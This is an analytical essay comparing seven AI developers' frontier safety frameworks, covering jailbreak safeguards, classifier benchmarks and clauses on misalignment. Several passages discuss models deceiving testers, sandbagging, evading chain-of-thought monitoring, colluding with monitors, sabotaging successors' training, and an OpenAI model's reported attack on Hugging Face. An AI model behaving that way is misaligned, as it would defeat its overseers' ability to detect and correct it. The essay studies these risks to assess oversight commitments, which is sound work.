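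These are good measurements. Counting successes against resources spent accounts for a user who tries 100 jailbreaks, and counting accounts covers one who returns after a ban. If the last column contained numbers, this would be the easiest of the seven misuse clauses to check.

There are some decent reasons for leaving the numbers out of the framework. The right figure depends on the launch, since a model for a few hundred hospital researchers needs different limits from a free chatbot. An attacker might also use a published detection rate to work out how many attempts to plan for. OpenAI could still publish a rough figure after a launch. The company promises to publish information about the safeguards on models above the High threshold, but it may redact or summarise that information, and it doesn't promise to include the efficacy thresholds.

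#### Required safeguards and possible ones

OpenAI's framework does not require the company to use any particular safeguard in the table. For biological and cyber risks, the main text requires misuse safeguards "meeting High standard" and refers to an appendix for that standard. However, the appendix lists "possible examples" of safeguards that OpenAI "could consider". The only standard is therefore the main text's requirement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

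So the listed safeguards are only potential. OpenAI could launch a High model without an output classifier and still keep its commitments, as long as it judged its other measures sufficient. The same appendix is firmer on security, where OpenAI "will require" its sixteen practices. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI specifies no level of assurance. That seems right about misuse, where there aren't even any required measures for an auditor to check.

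OpenAI may also reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a model with similar dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. The public acknowledgement is useful, but readers who never knew the original requirements would have trouble judging how much OpenAI had reduced them.

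OpenAI's companion document, the Frontier Governance Framework, is even vaguer. OpenAI promises to reduce risks to "acceptable levels" and not to deploy a model that exceeds them, but the section on safety mitigations leaves out the three steps and the efficacy thresholds. Since California's law seems to bind OpenAI only to the companion, the most demanding part of the procedure is probably voluntary. The companion does add one useful duty, which is to document why OpenAI considers the remaining risk acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions in which that reasoning would no longer hold. An auditor could compare those conditions with what happened after launch.

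Outsiders may get to see more than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promises them. Under the framework, OpenAI brings in third parties to attack its safeguards if it decides that a launch warrants it and good testers are available. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These assessors could ask for the efficacy thresholds and say whether they were sensible.

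### Anthropic's first classifiers as a benchmark

Anthropic names its safeguards and promises to use them. At its lowest weapons threshold, it "will maintain or improve on" protections that include "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers".

Constitutional Classifiers are input and output classifiers that Anthropic trains from a constitution, a written set of rules describing which content to allow and which to block. A language model uses the rules to write many example requests and answers, both harmless and harmful, and the classifiers learn from these to tell the two apart. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can revise the rules and generate new examples, which is much quicker than collecting real ones.

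Anthropic published test results for an early version of the classifiers in 2025. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against a model without the classifiers and 4.4% against the same model with them. The policy doesn't include any test scores or identify a version. Since the clause describes the ASL-3 protections, "initial" presumably means the classifiers in place when Anthropic activated those protections in May 2025.

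Testers can use a past system as a benchmark without an agreed unit of robustness, by running the same jailbreaks against the old and new classifiers and counting how many get past each. If 40 of 1,000 get past the old classifiers and 60 get past the new ones, Anthropic has broken its promise. The word "robust" on its own allows no such comparison. The clause sets an outcome standard based on an existing product instead of a named attacker.

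The result depends heavily on which jailbreaks the testers choose. Jailbreaks from 2025 would make the new classifiers look better than they are, because Anthropic's engineers have had time to train the classifiers against them. Newly invented ones might defeat both systems. Suppose the old classifiers block 20% of this year's best jailbreaks and the new ones block 25%. Anthropic would have kept its promise even though three out of four attacks succeeded, because the benchmark only requires the new classifiers to do at least as well as the old ones, even if attacks have improved.

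It also takes no account of how capable the model behind the classifiers is. A jailbreak today would give the user help from a much more capable model than it would have in 2025, so an equally robust classifier now leaves more risk. Anthropic partly addresses this by saying that it expects to meet its recommendation for the whole industry, which calls for a strong argument that jailbreaks are hard to use "reliably" and "sustainably". Those words are well chosen, because a jailbreak that works once and then fails is of limited use to someone who needs months of help in a laboratory. As with theft, though, Anthropic doesn't guarantee that it will meet the recommendation.

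Outsiders could carry out only half of the test. Anyone with an account can attack the current classifiers, although Anthropic might ban them for it. The company's bug bounties also pay people to do so with permission. But the old classifiers are on Anthropic's computers. Unless the company keeps them working and lets testers use them, outsiders have to compare new results with old published scores, which came from different jailbreaks and a different model. An external reviewer of Anthropic's Risk Reports would be well placed to ask for a proper comparison.

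#### The rest of the clause

The other measures in Anthropic's clause have no benchmark. They include "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". A vaccine researcher might need answers that the classifiers would block. Anthropic doesn't specify how it decides whom to trust or how many people may have an exemption. Anyone who took over an exempt account would get past the classifiers without a jailbreak. The clause also lists red-teaming (hiring people to attack the safeguards), bug bounties and threat intelligence, but sets no minimum for any of them. Earlier editions organised these matters under seven criteria for deployment safeguards.

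Two qualifications affect how binding the clause is. Anthropic could replace the classifiers with something it considered equally robust, as it could with the security controls. A footnote also describes the column that contains the clause as an overview of commitments from elsewhere in the policy and related documents, "not as indicating any separate or additional plans". Anyone who claimed that Anthropic had broken the clause might therefore first have to find the original commitment.

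For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as those for ASL-3 to a wider set of uses. It recommends a more exact standard to the industry, under which even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak such models reliably. A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. A company could check its protections against this standard by hiring such a team and seeing what it managed to extract. Anthropic's own plan doesn't adopt the standard.

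At its threshold for automated research, Anthropic also aims for its internal testers to become better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. This goal is easier to check, since Anthropic could count what each group finds, although bounty participants may not report everything they discover.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft

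The misuse wording for these four companies comes from the editions that METR surveyed in December 2025. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since issued new editions.

Google DeepMind must find a safety case adequate before the general release of a model at a critical level for misuse. The case covers a set of safeguards that "may include" further safety training and monitoring for misuse, so neither measure is required.

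A safety case is better suited than OpenAI's procedure to safeguards that depend on each other. In the earlier example, the classifier let through one jailbreak in a hundred, and the user needed around 20 accounts. A safety case can cover the classifier, the ban and the difficulty of opening new accounts in a single argument, while thresholds for separate safeguards could miss a weakness in how they fit together. But a missed number is much harder to explain away than a weak argument, and Google DeepMind doesn't commit to any number.

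Meta names no safeguards in its central duty. When a model reaches Meta's high threshold, one step below critical, Meta has to bring the risk down to "moderate levels" before release. It defines both levels by how much a model helps someone carry out a threat scenario, and the scenarios are fairly specific. In one, small groups with low or moderate skill can consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures in biology. An auditor could give people with that level of skill similar but harmless procedures, let half the people use the protected model, and compare the results. The auditor would then have to decide how large a difference was too large, because Meta gives no figure.

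Meta specifies an outcome rather than particular safeguards, which has a clear advantage when a company publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then run the model without the company's classifiers or account monitoring, so requiring the company to install them would achieve almost nothing. But a requirement to reach a moderate level of risk would still apply, and the company would have to meet it by changing the model itself.

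Amazon and Microsoft mainly give examples of safeguards. As with its security controls, Amazon describes concrete current measures, such as screening its training data and filtering requests and answers, but makes only a vague promise to "apply appropriate safeguards" when a model reaches a threshold. Microsoft's examples include training models to refuse, monitoring for abuse and releasing a model in stages, starting with trusted users. Neither company specifies which measures a particular dangerous model would get.

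Microsoft at least explains why it isn't more specific. In the February 2026 edition of its framework, it aims for "flexibility and durability" and outlines processes that can incorporate new evaluations and techniques as they mature. That is a sensible reason to leave the technique unspecified, since today's best classifier may be obsolete in a year, but a weaker reason to leave out the result that safeguards should achieve. A company can state how much effort a jailbreak should take and still change its classifier freely.

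### xAI's limit of one answer in twenty

xAI started with a list of examples too. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), from February of that year, it listed refusal training, input and output filters, and "circuit breakers", which interrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. These were safeguards that xAI "may potentially utilize", and the company put off setting any thresholds until a later edition.

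The 20 August 2025 edition of xAI's framework sets a numerical limit for deployment, which METR quotes as "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". The limit is worded firmly, although xAI (2025) kept the tentative "may utilize" in its description of the framework as a whole. None of the other six developers' misuse clauses has a comparable figure.

To measure the rate, xAI uses an internal set of harmless and restricted biology and chemistry questions that it developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The company counts how many of the restricted questions the model answers. If there were 200 of them, the model would pass with nine answers and fail with ten. Anyone with the questions and access to the model could repeat the count and get roughly the same result.

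However, the questions are not public, and the figure means little without them because the limit counts every answer equally. A model that refused 199 crude requests for a weapon but answered one careful question about the hardest step in making it would have a rate of 0.5%, well within the limit. That one answer could be more dangerous than ten vague answers to easy questions.

The clause also doesn't specify whether xAI asks each question plainly or tries to jailbreak the model. This matters because a serious attacker won't stop at the first refusal. If each wording had an independent 5% chance of working, a user who tried 20 wordings would have about a 64% chance of getting an answer.

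The limit does not cover cyberattacks. In the same edition, xAI relied on its basic refusal policy for them, on the grounds that outside testers had found its models less able than a human professional at realistic hacking tasks. It was still looking for critical steps in a cyberattack that it could block, as it had done for chemical and biological weapons.

Later test results varied widely with the choice of questions. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the rate at which the model complied with harmful requests rounded to zero in ordinary chat. When testers added jailbreaks to the user's message, the rate was 1% in one configuration of the model and 2% in the other. It was 30% on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that a model carries out with tools.

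A rate of 30% is at least six times what xAI's limit would allow, but it does not breach the limit, which covers only restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI wrote that the model refused most of the AgentHarm requests and that the company would explore further measures, such as real-time monitoring. A developer can evidently stay well within a limit for chat while its model carries out nearly a third of the harmful tasks in another test. As more people use models to carry out tasks, a limit on answered questions will cover a smaller share of the risk.

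A limit on answers can also push a developer towards refusing too much. A model that refused every question about biology would get a perfect score but be useless to a hospital. SpaceXAI, a name that xAI now also uses, says the risks of refusing routine biological work and of helping malicious users are "equally serious". Many biosecurity researchers would probably disagree, since a refusal usually only delays a scientist, while a successful attack could kill many people. But if the company believes this, it would make sense for the clause to set two limits, one on restricted questions answered and one on harmless questions refused. xAI's benchmark contains both kinds of question, but the clause sets a limit only for the restricted ones.

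xAI may have changed or dropped the limit since then. xAI (2025) issued a renamed framework dated 30 December, and xAI (2026) replaced that with an edition that took effect on 30 June. The December edition was also meant to satisfy California's law. If the limit of one in twenty survives in the current edition, it may therefore be legally binding, and an outsider could check it more easily than almost any other promise about misuse.

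### The misuse clauses side by side

Outsiders can test misuse safeguards more easily than weight security. Anyone with an account can see whether a model answers a dangerous question, but trying to break into a data centre requires the company's permission. However, only xAI's clause sets a pass mark for judging the answers. A researcher who got a usable recipe from another company's model after 30 hours of jailbreaking would have no stated standard to compare that result with. Even with xAI, the researcher would need the company's list of questions to show that it had missed its pass mark.

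| Developer | What the clause promises | Kind of wording | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Safeguards for each route to harm, with an efficacy threshold for each safeguard | Outcome standard, with unpublished thresholds | Required before deployment, but the listed safeguards are only "possible examples" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | "Appropriate" mitigations that bring risk to "acceptable levels" | Bare adjectives | No deployment above acceptable levels, in the document OpenAI uses for California's law |
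| Anthropic | Classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, trusted-user access, red-teaming, bug bounties | Outcome standard based on a past system, plus named measures | "Will maintain or improve on", though "specifics may change" |
| Google DeepMind | A safety case that the company finds adequate | Outcome standard, with named measures as examples | Required before general release, but the measures are ones it "may include" |
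| Meta (high threshold) | Risk reduced to "moderate levels" | Outcome standard | Required before release |
| Amazon | "Appropriate safeguards", with current measures as examples | Bare adjective, plus named measures | "Will apply", but no particular measure is promised |
| Microsoft | Refusals, abuse monitoring, staged release | Named measures | Examples only |
| xAI (August 2025 edition) | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions | Measured requirement | A criterion for deployment, which later editions may have changed |

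## Clauses on models that act against their developers' intentions

Danger can come from the model itself, as well as from people who steal or misuse it. Researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Such a model might lie about its work, hide flaws in the software it writes, or resist being corrected or shut down by its developers. Developers usually call this risk "misalignment" or "loss of control" in their frameworks.

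A misaligned model can abuse the access its developer gives it, as a dishonest employee could. This access includes passwords and permission to edit code, and the developer may also ask the model to help test its successor. Identity checks on customers do nothing to prevent this abuse, and encrypting the weights does little, because the model is already running inside the company. However, Google DeepMind points out that protections against theft also guard against a model copying its own weights to outside computers. The harm can begin long before a launch, so a clause that covers only public releases may apply too late.

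Testing is also less reliable here, because a chatbot that behaves honestly in a test may not do so when it isn't being watched. By contrast, a tester who gets a usable weapon recipe from a chatbot knows that the safeguard failed. Anthropic gives a similar reason for not guaranteeing safety in this area, which is that the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". OpenAI plans for a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than in real use. It proposes to find a testing method that overcomes this, or else to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

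### When the duty begins

The rows for Microsoft, Amazon and Meta describe the editions that METR surveyed in December 2025.

| Developer | What triggers the clause | What the company then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High capability in cyberattacks | Have safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Three tiers of autonomy and deception, mostly "exploratory" | Apply "appropriate" mitigations |
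| Google DeepMind | Enough stealth and situational awareness that the company cannot rule out the model undermining human control | Assess the risk periodically, and add safeguards if the risk is unacceptable |
| Anthropic | Heavy reliance on the model, wide access and some capacity for subterfuge | Report on the model, the monitoring and the risk |
| xAI (June 2026 edition) | No stated threshold | Judge the risk acceptable before release |
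| Microsoft | Advanced autonomy, including AI research | Choose mitigations to suit the level of risk |
| Amazon | Automated AI research | Apply "appropriate safeguards" |
| Meta | None | Nothing specific to this risk |

OpenAI's main trigger for safeguards against misalignment covers only one of the three dangers it tracks, cyberattacks, a limit that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes. OpenAI sensibly includes cyberattacks because a model skilled at hacking might break out of its sandbox or get past the monitoring. But a model with High capability in AI self-improvement triggers only security controls. OpenAI defines that level as equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Such a model could write much of the code for its successor, where hidden flaws might do the most damage.

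If a model can carry out long tasks without human direction, OpenAI may also require a report on misalignment safeguards for High capability in any of the three areas. But it lists this only as a "potential response", so it is hard to treat as a promise.

The term "large-scale internal deployment" is also imprecise. OpenAI doesn't say how many users or copies make a deployment large-scale. It is also unclear whether testing counts as deployment, so the company could argue that its safeguard clause doesn't cover a model still in testing. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the company warned about the growing risks of developing and testing models internally, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

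Google DeepMind's trigger is more cautious because it applies when the company "cannot rule out" serious harm to human control. Anthropic's trigger depends partly on how people use the model, so a company could stay below it by keeping a fairly deceptive model away from sensitive systems. This seems right, since the model is much less dangerous without access to them.

#### Autonomy thresholds at Microsoft and Amazon

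Microsoft and Amazon have thresholds related to this risk, but they concern what a model can do by itself, not whether it would use that ability against its developers. METR lists "Advanced Autonomy", including AI research, among the dangers that Microsoft covers, and automated AI research among Amazon's.

Whether a model can work on its own is a separate question from whether it will act against its developers' intentions. A model could run a research project for a month and do exactly what its developers wanted, while a less capable one could insert a flaw into a program that nobody reviews. Autonomy is still a reasonable trigger for safeguards, because a model that can't work alone has few chances to cause a catastrophe. But once a model crosses the threshold, Amazon promises the same "appropriate safeguards" that it promises for weapons and cyberattacks, and Microsoft's examples, such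 as refusals and abuse monitoring, mainly restrain users. A company could apply all of those safeguards without ever checking what its model does in the company's own code.

Meta's framework covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Its requirement to reduce risk to "moderate levels" might apply to a model that could launch a cyberattack on its own, because the ability would matter regardless of who directed it. But the framework has no clause specifically about deception or sabotage.

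### OpenAI's claims about a model's values

Once the trigger applies, OpenAI approaches misalignment much as it approaches misuse, by listing claims that its safeguards might establish. One is "value alignment", for which OpenAI would have to demonstrate that the model consistently applies human values in new situations and has shown "sufficiently minimal indications of misaligned behaviors like deception or scheming".

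Suppose testers give a model 1,000 invented office tasks and catch it deceiving them in three. OpenAI gives no figure for deciding whether three is "sufficiently minimal". Three may be tolerable if the model exaggerated how carefully it had checked a spreadsheet, and alarming if it switched off a monitoring tool. A single number would not capture that difference well, but OpenAI could at least name some kinds of behaviour for which one occurrence would be too many.

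The claim also relies on signs of misalignment that testers can see, and a model that schemes well may leave none and pass. OpenAI's framework has a better requirement elsewhere. If OpenAI finds that a model can and tends to undermine its safeguards, for example by colluding with another model that is supposed to monitor it, OpenAI would have to show that the safeguards work despite that behaviour. But this requirement is another "potential response", and it depends on OpenAI discovering the problem first.

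*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits the company for covering misalignment during internal use, which the previous edition barely covered, but calls the proposed directions for safeguards "quite concerning/inadequate". That judgment seems fair for the value alignment claim, but less fair for the idea of testing safeguards against a model that tries to defeat them.

OpenAI's companion document describes the risk in more detail but gives less guidance on what to do. At its second tier, a model can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. At the third, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control. OpenAI attaches no particular safeguard to either tier, only an instruction to apply "appropriate" mitigations. The document also covers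 internal use in only "some cases".

### Google DeepMind's assessments

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, had two exploratory levels for misalignment. Google DeepMind was still researching how to handle a model at the higher level. It called the levels "intended for illustration only" and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk, so a model could have reached either level without failing any stated test.

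Version 3.1 replaced these with a single tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. A model has situational awareness if it can discover and use relevant details of its setting, such as which of its actions are logged, and stealth if it can get around basic oversight. Above this level, Google DeepMind relies on its thresholds for automated AI research, where it also requires a safety case.

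At the tracked level, the company "will carry out" periodic assessments of the remaining risk, which must take account of high-risk internal uses such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards "such as" monitoring the chain of thought. It must also judge the risk acceptable before any high-risk internal deployment. Requiring this judgment before internal deployment is better than requiring it before public launch, although the company can continue developing the model without it.

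The framework requires periodic assessments but leaves most of the details open. "Periodic" could mean monthly or yearly. The safeguards "may include" monitoring, audits, alignment training and limits on what the model can access, so none of them is compulsory. For security, the company only has to find its protections adequate, and the framework recommends no security level. According to frontierrisk, version 3.1 improves the framework overall but still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

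Google DeepMind can proceed without showing that its safeguards are sufficient if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. This is an especially doubtful way to accept the risk, because evidence about propensities comes largely from watching how models behave. A model reaches this level precisely because it has some ability to notice its circumstances and avoid oversight, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence than a simpler model's would be. The exception would be safer if it required evidence that the model couldn't easily fake, or a working safeguard as well.

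### Anthropic's promise to report

Anthropic gives the most concrete account of how a model acting against its developer's intentions could cause harm. It is concerned about a model inside an AI company that manipulates how its successors are trained, or the evidence people use to judge whether they are safe. The threshold covers sabotage that would irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.

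Under its own plan for such models, Anthropic "will detail" in its Risk Reports the models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring practices and the overall level of risk. An outsider could check whether a report covers each of these topics, but the clause doesn't require the monitoring to be effective. Anthropic would keep this promise even if it honestly reported that it monitored only a tenth of its models' internal activity.

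The more specific measures are in Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. A developer should make a strong argument that its models won't carry out this kind of sabotage. While the risk is merely plausible, the argument may be fairly simple and rest on what the models can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it will probably need some combination of four things:

- Dividing up internal systems, restricting access and reviewing code, so that a model has few opportunities for sabotage.
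- Tests showing that the model can't carry out irreversible sabotage, which would generally mean sabotage that nobody notices.
- Monitoring or restricting how the company uses the model internally.
- Evidence that the model doesn't tend to deceive, manipulate or sabotage its users.

This is a much better basis for an audit than the promise to report. An auditor could choose an internal tool, list what the model can change through it, and ask who would notice those changes. Combining restricted access with evidence about the model's honesty is also sensible, because the restrictions still limit the damage if that evidence is wrong.

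Anthropic expects to meet this standard continually but does not guarantee it, giving as its reason that models may learn to manipulate tests. This is a good reason not to promise that sabotage will never happen, but a weaker reason not to promise code review, which Anthropic can carry out however the model behaves. Anthropic's plan for automated research includes firmer monitoring commitments, but they apply at a higher threshold.

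### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI took a very different approach in its August 2025 framework. It set a criterion for deploying a model, which *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from AI Lab Watch, quotes as "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

*A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems* introduces MASK, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that tests whether a model will knowingly contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Its more than 1,000 public examples include professional communication, reporting of statistics and requests for disinformation.

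In an invented example, a shop instructs a model to promote a magnetic bracelet. When a customer asks whether the bracelet cures arthritis, the model answers yes, though it answers no without the sales instructions. The first answer is a lie because it contradicts the belief the model otherwise states. If the model had answered yes both times, it would have been wrong but not dishonest.

A model passes xAI's test if it lies less than half the time. This threshold is very precise but also very lenient, since a model could lie on 499 of 1,000 questions and still pass.

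The larger problem is what MASK measures, and a stricter limit would not solve it. In the bracelet example, the model lies because someone pushes it to, but the serious danger is a model that lies to its developers to protect a goal of its own. Such a model might score perfectly on MASK, since lying about bracelets would not serve its goal. An obedient model that wrote whatever its user wanted might fail the benchmark and yet never deceive its developers.

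*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". This goes slightly too far, because a model that readily lies under pressure is harder to supervise. But a pass would offer very little reassurance about sabotage even if the limit were one lie in a hundred.

#### A model that missed the limit

A week after publishing the framework, xAI announced that it had released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that the model's dishonesty rate was 71.9%, above the framework's limit of 50%. The post adds that xAI did not directly acknowledge breaking its framework.

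xAI gave two reasons for considering the release safe. The model was less capable than Grok 4 in areas that could help with attacks, and xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. The first reason has some force, since a weaker model can usually do less damage. The second is unconvincing for loss of control. A programming model can run commands and change software, which gives it more opportunity for sabotage than a chatbot has.

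As with Anthropic's late evaluations, the figure made the lapse easy to identify, because an outsider needed only xAI's published result. xAI had to defend the release on other grounds, but the figure did not prevent it.

The 30 June 2026 edition of xAI's framework no longer contains the MASK criterion or any other figure for loss of control, although in December 2025 xAI still described the framework as setting out "quantitative thresholds". The June edition also omits the earlier limit of one answer in twenty on restricted biology and chemistry questions.

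In place of the figure, xAI describes training against deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), tests of agents in sandboxes, and monitoring after release. These measures are more relevant to sabotage than MASK was. But xAI doesn't state how well a model must do in any of them, and promises only that it won't proceed unless it finds the risk acceptable. It calls exact loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". That is a fair reason not to predict a specific disaster, but xAI could still set a pass mark for its sandbox tests.

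### OpenAI's alert time

OpenAI now has a figure for this risk too, though not in either of its frameworks. It expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI designed the system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting "concerning activity". Classifiers flag suspicious activity for automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, actions and tool use. OpenAI now requires enhanced monitoring for advanced models that can use external tools, the magazine reports. The monitoring has an overhead of about 20% of computing power, according to Constantin.

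The 30 minutes begin when the system detects something, so an attack it misses would never count as late. A company could measure the misses by instructing a model to attempt sabotage and counting how often the monitoring catches it. If the monitoring caught 180 of 200 attempts, the company would know that one in ten got through, at least for attempts of that kind. That rate would measure the danger much more directly than a score on MASK.

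OpenAI's rules on timing may also become stricter. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It was working on a framework to codify this. A binding rule like this would apply during training, so nobody would have to decide whether internal use had become "large-scale".

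## Safeguards left to be specified later

Frameworks are least specific about safeguards for the most dangerous models. A company can list the protections it already uses, but its highest thresholds concern models that nobody had built when it wrote the framework. For those thresholds, companies tend to say they will specify safeguards later, which is sensible if they do so before such a model exists. Two companies have since had to turn an unfinished clause into working protections, Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in August and September 2026, so there is some evidence about how well this approach works.

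### Wording at the highest levels

In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's highest level, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from only a broad goal. For Critical models in all three areas that OpenAI tracks, version 2 of the Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that "would meet a Critical standard", but that standard did not exist when OpenAI wrote the requirement.

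The halt is firmer than most of the seven developers' commitments. It also gives OpenAI a good reason to write the standard early, since the company would have to stop its own training runs without one. However, OpenAI doesn't say where it has to specify the safeguards or whether anyone outside has to see them, so an internal memo might be enough. It did write that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, so readers can look for the safeguards there.

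The trigger for AI self-improvement could make the halt come late. A model can reach Critical by producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example. If OpenAI waited three months to be sure, it would have built about three generations before the halt began. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but gives no test for "superhuman".

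Microsoft is more specific about its plans. In the edition of its framework current in late 2025, it wrote that security requirements for models at its critical level "will likely include" hardened workstations and limits on bandwidth. A bandwidth limit would slow down a thief who had already got in. But "likely" makes this a forecast, so Microsoft could omit both measures without breaking a promise.

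Google DeepMind recommends a higher security level, RAND's level 4, for fully automated research. Roughly, that level should stop most attacks by the leading state hacking groups. The recommendation is for the field as a whole, so no particular company has a duty to reach that level.

#### Anthropic's plan for automated research

Anthropic's trigger for its highest threshold is unusually exact. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective computing power grows ninefold. A year at double speed would bring two normal years of progress, multiplying effective computing power by 9 × 9, or 81.

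Anthropic gives two versions of the safeguards for such a model, one as its plan for itself and one as its recommendation for the whole industry.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers | A strong argument that theft won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, which would probably take security near RAND's level 4 |
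| Insiders | Log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems | Controls strong enough to restrict even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers |
| The model's own goals | Assess the model's behaviour systematically, and test the methods of assessment | A strong argument that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself |

Anthropic's own plan mostly describes work it will do, while its recommendations describe results. Anthropic could finish every moonshot project, learn that none of the ideas worked, and still have kept to its plan. An auditor could more easily check the promise to log everything, by picking a training run and asking for its records.

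The same difference appears in the clause on novel weapons. Anthropic recommends security near level 4, but its own plan only extends ASL-3, which it designed against attackers without government backing.

Anthropic says it doesn't promise more because, if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says it therefore can't commit to the recommendations "unilaterally and unconditionally", though it has made separate commitments that apply if it is confident that its competitors are following the recommendations. The argument is fairly strong for level 4 security, which might slow all of a company's research, but weaker for restrictions on the chief executive's access, which would probably be far less of a burden.

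### ASL-3 in May 2025

Anthropic summarised ASL-3 as two required outcomes in version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025. Safeguards on deployed models had to be robust to "persistent attempts" at misuse, and security had to keep the weights "highly protected" against theft by non-state attackers.

Eight days later Anthropic activated ASL-3 for its new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but had not established this. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it, so the trigger worked as written even though the evidence was unclear.

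Anthropic's announcement and accompanying report described the measures behind each result. The word "persistent" mattered for misuse, because someone who keeps trying will probably find a jailbreak eventually. Besides blocking requests with Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic therefore paid outsiders to report jailbreaks and used threat intelligence to learn of others, so that it could repair the classifiers after a failure.

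On security, the announcement counted more than 100 controls, including a two-person rule for access to the weights and the limits on outgoing data.

An outsider could have predicted much of this, though mostly from other documents. Anthropic had described the two-person rule in its non-binding plans of October 2024 and published tests of an early version of the classifiers. Its ASL-2 standard already included a bounty for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request. A reader could have guessed at encryption and passwords from the words "highly protected" alone, but would have been unlikely to guess at a bandwidth limit.

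This case mostly supports specifying the measures later. Anthropic had named the kind of attacker in advance, so it could look for measures that would stop that kind of attacker. If Anthropic had fixed a list in 2023, when it published its first policy, it would probably have left out the classifiers. Anthropic also described the measures publicly when it activated them.

But Anthropic alone decided whether it had reached the two results, "highly protected" and "robust". It had promised to assess its safeguards before deployment, but it set no score for either result that an outsider could compare with the assessment. A security expert who thought the controls too weak could object only after the model was on sale.

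Version 2.2 specified even less about the next level, ASL-4. Anthropic wrote that it would explain what the level involved in "a future update", and promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before it trained or deployed a model that reached it. This deadline removes much of the danger in postponing the details, although Anthropic could still meet it by describing the safeguards only a day before training or deployment. Instead of specifying ASL-4, Anthropic has since built its recommendations around arguments for safety rather than numbered levels.

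### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had concluded this only the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Outsiders therefore had 27 days between the first warning and the release.

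#### Whether the framework came first

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before this point, but it apparently did not. On 18 August the company was still "in the process of rewriting" the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote the same day that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". When it confirmed the Critical rating two weeks later, it repeated version 2's threshold almost word for word and mentioned no new version.

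It is less clear whether OpenAI also broke its promise to halt development. The company never stopped all work on Astra. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and then continued on a smaller scale under stricter controls. On 7 August, it paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It delayed a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

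OpenAI could reply that the halt applied only until it had specified suitable safeguards, and that it published a list of controls on the day it gave the first warning. The framework's wording allows this reading because it doesn't say where the company must specify the safeguards. But this reading makes the halt close to a formality, since a company could write the standard in the same week it discovered the danger and carry on. OpenAI arguably complied with the clause as worded, but readers waiting for a Critical standard in the framework did not get one.

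#### The safeguards OpenAI named

The 7 August list was fairly general. It included isolated testing environments, restricted network access, encrypted weights and monitoring of Astra's chain of thought whenever the model acted as an agent.

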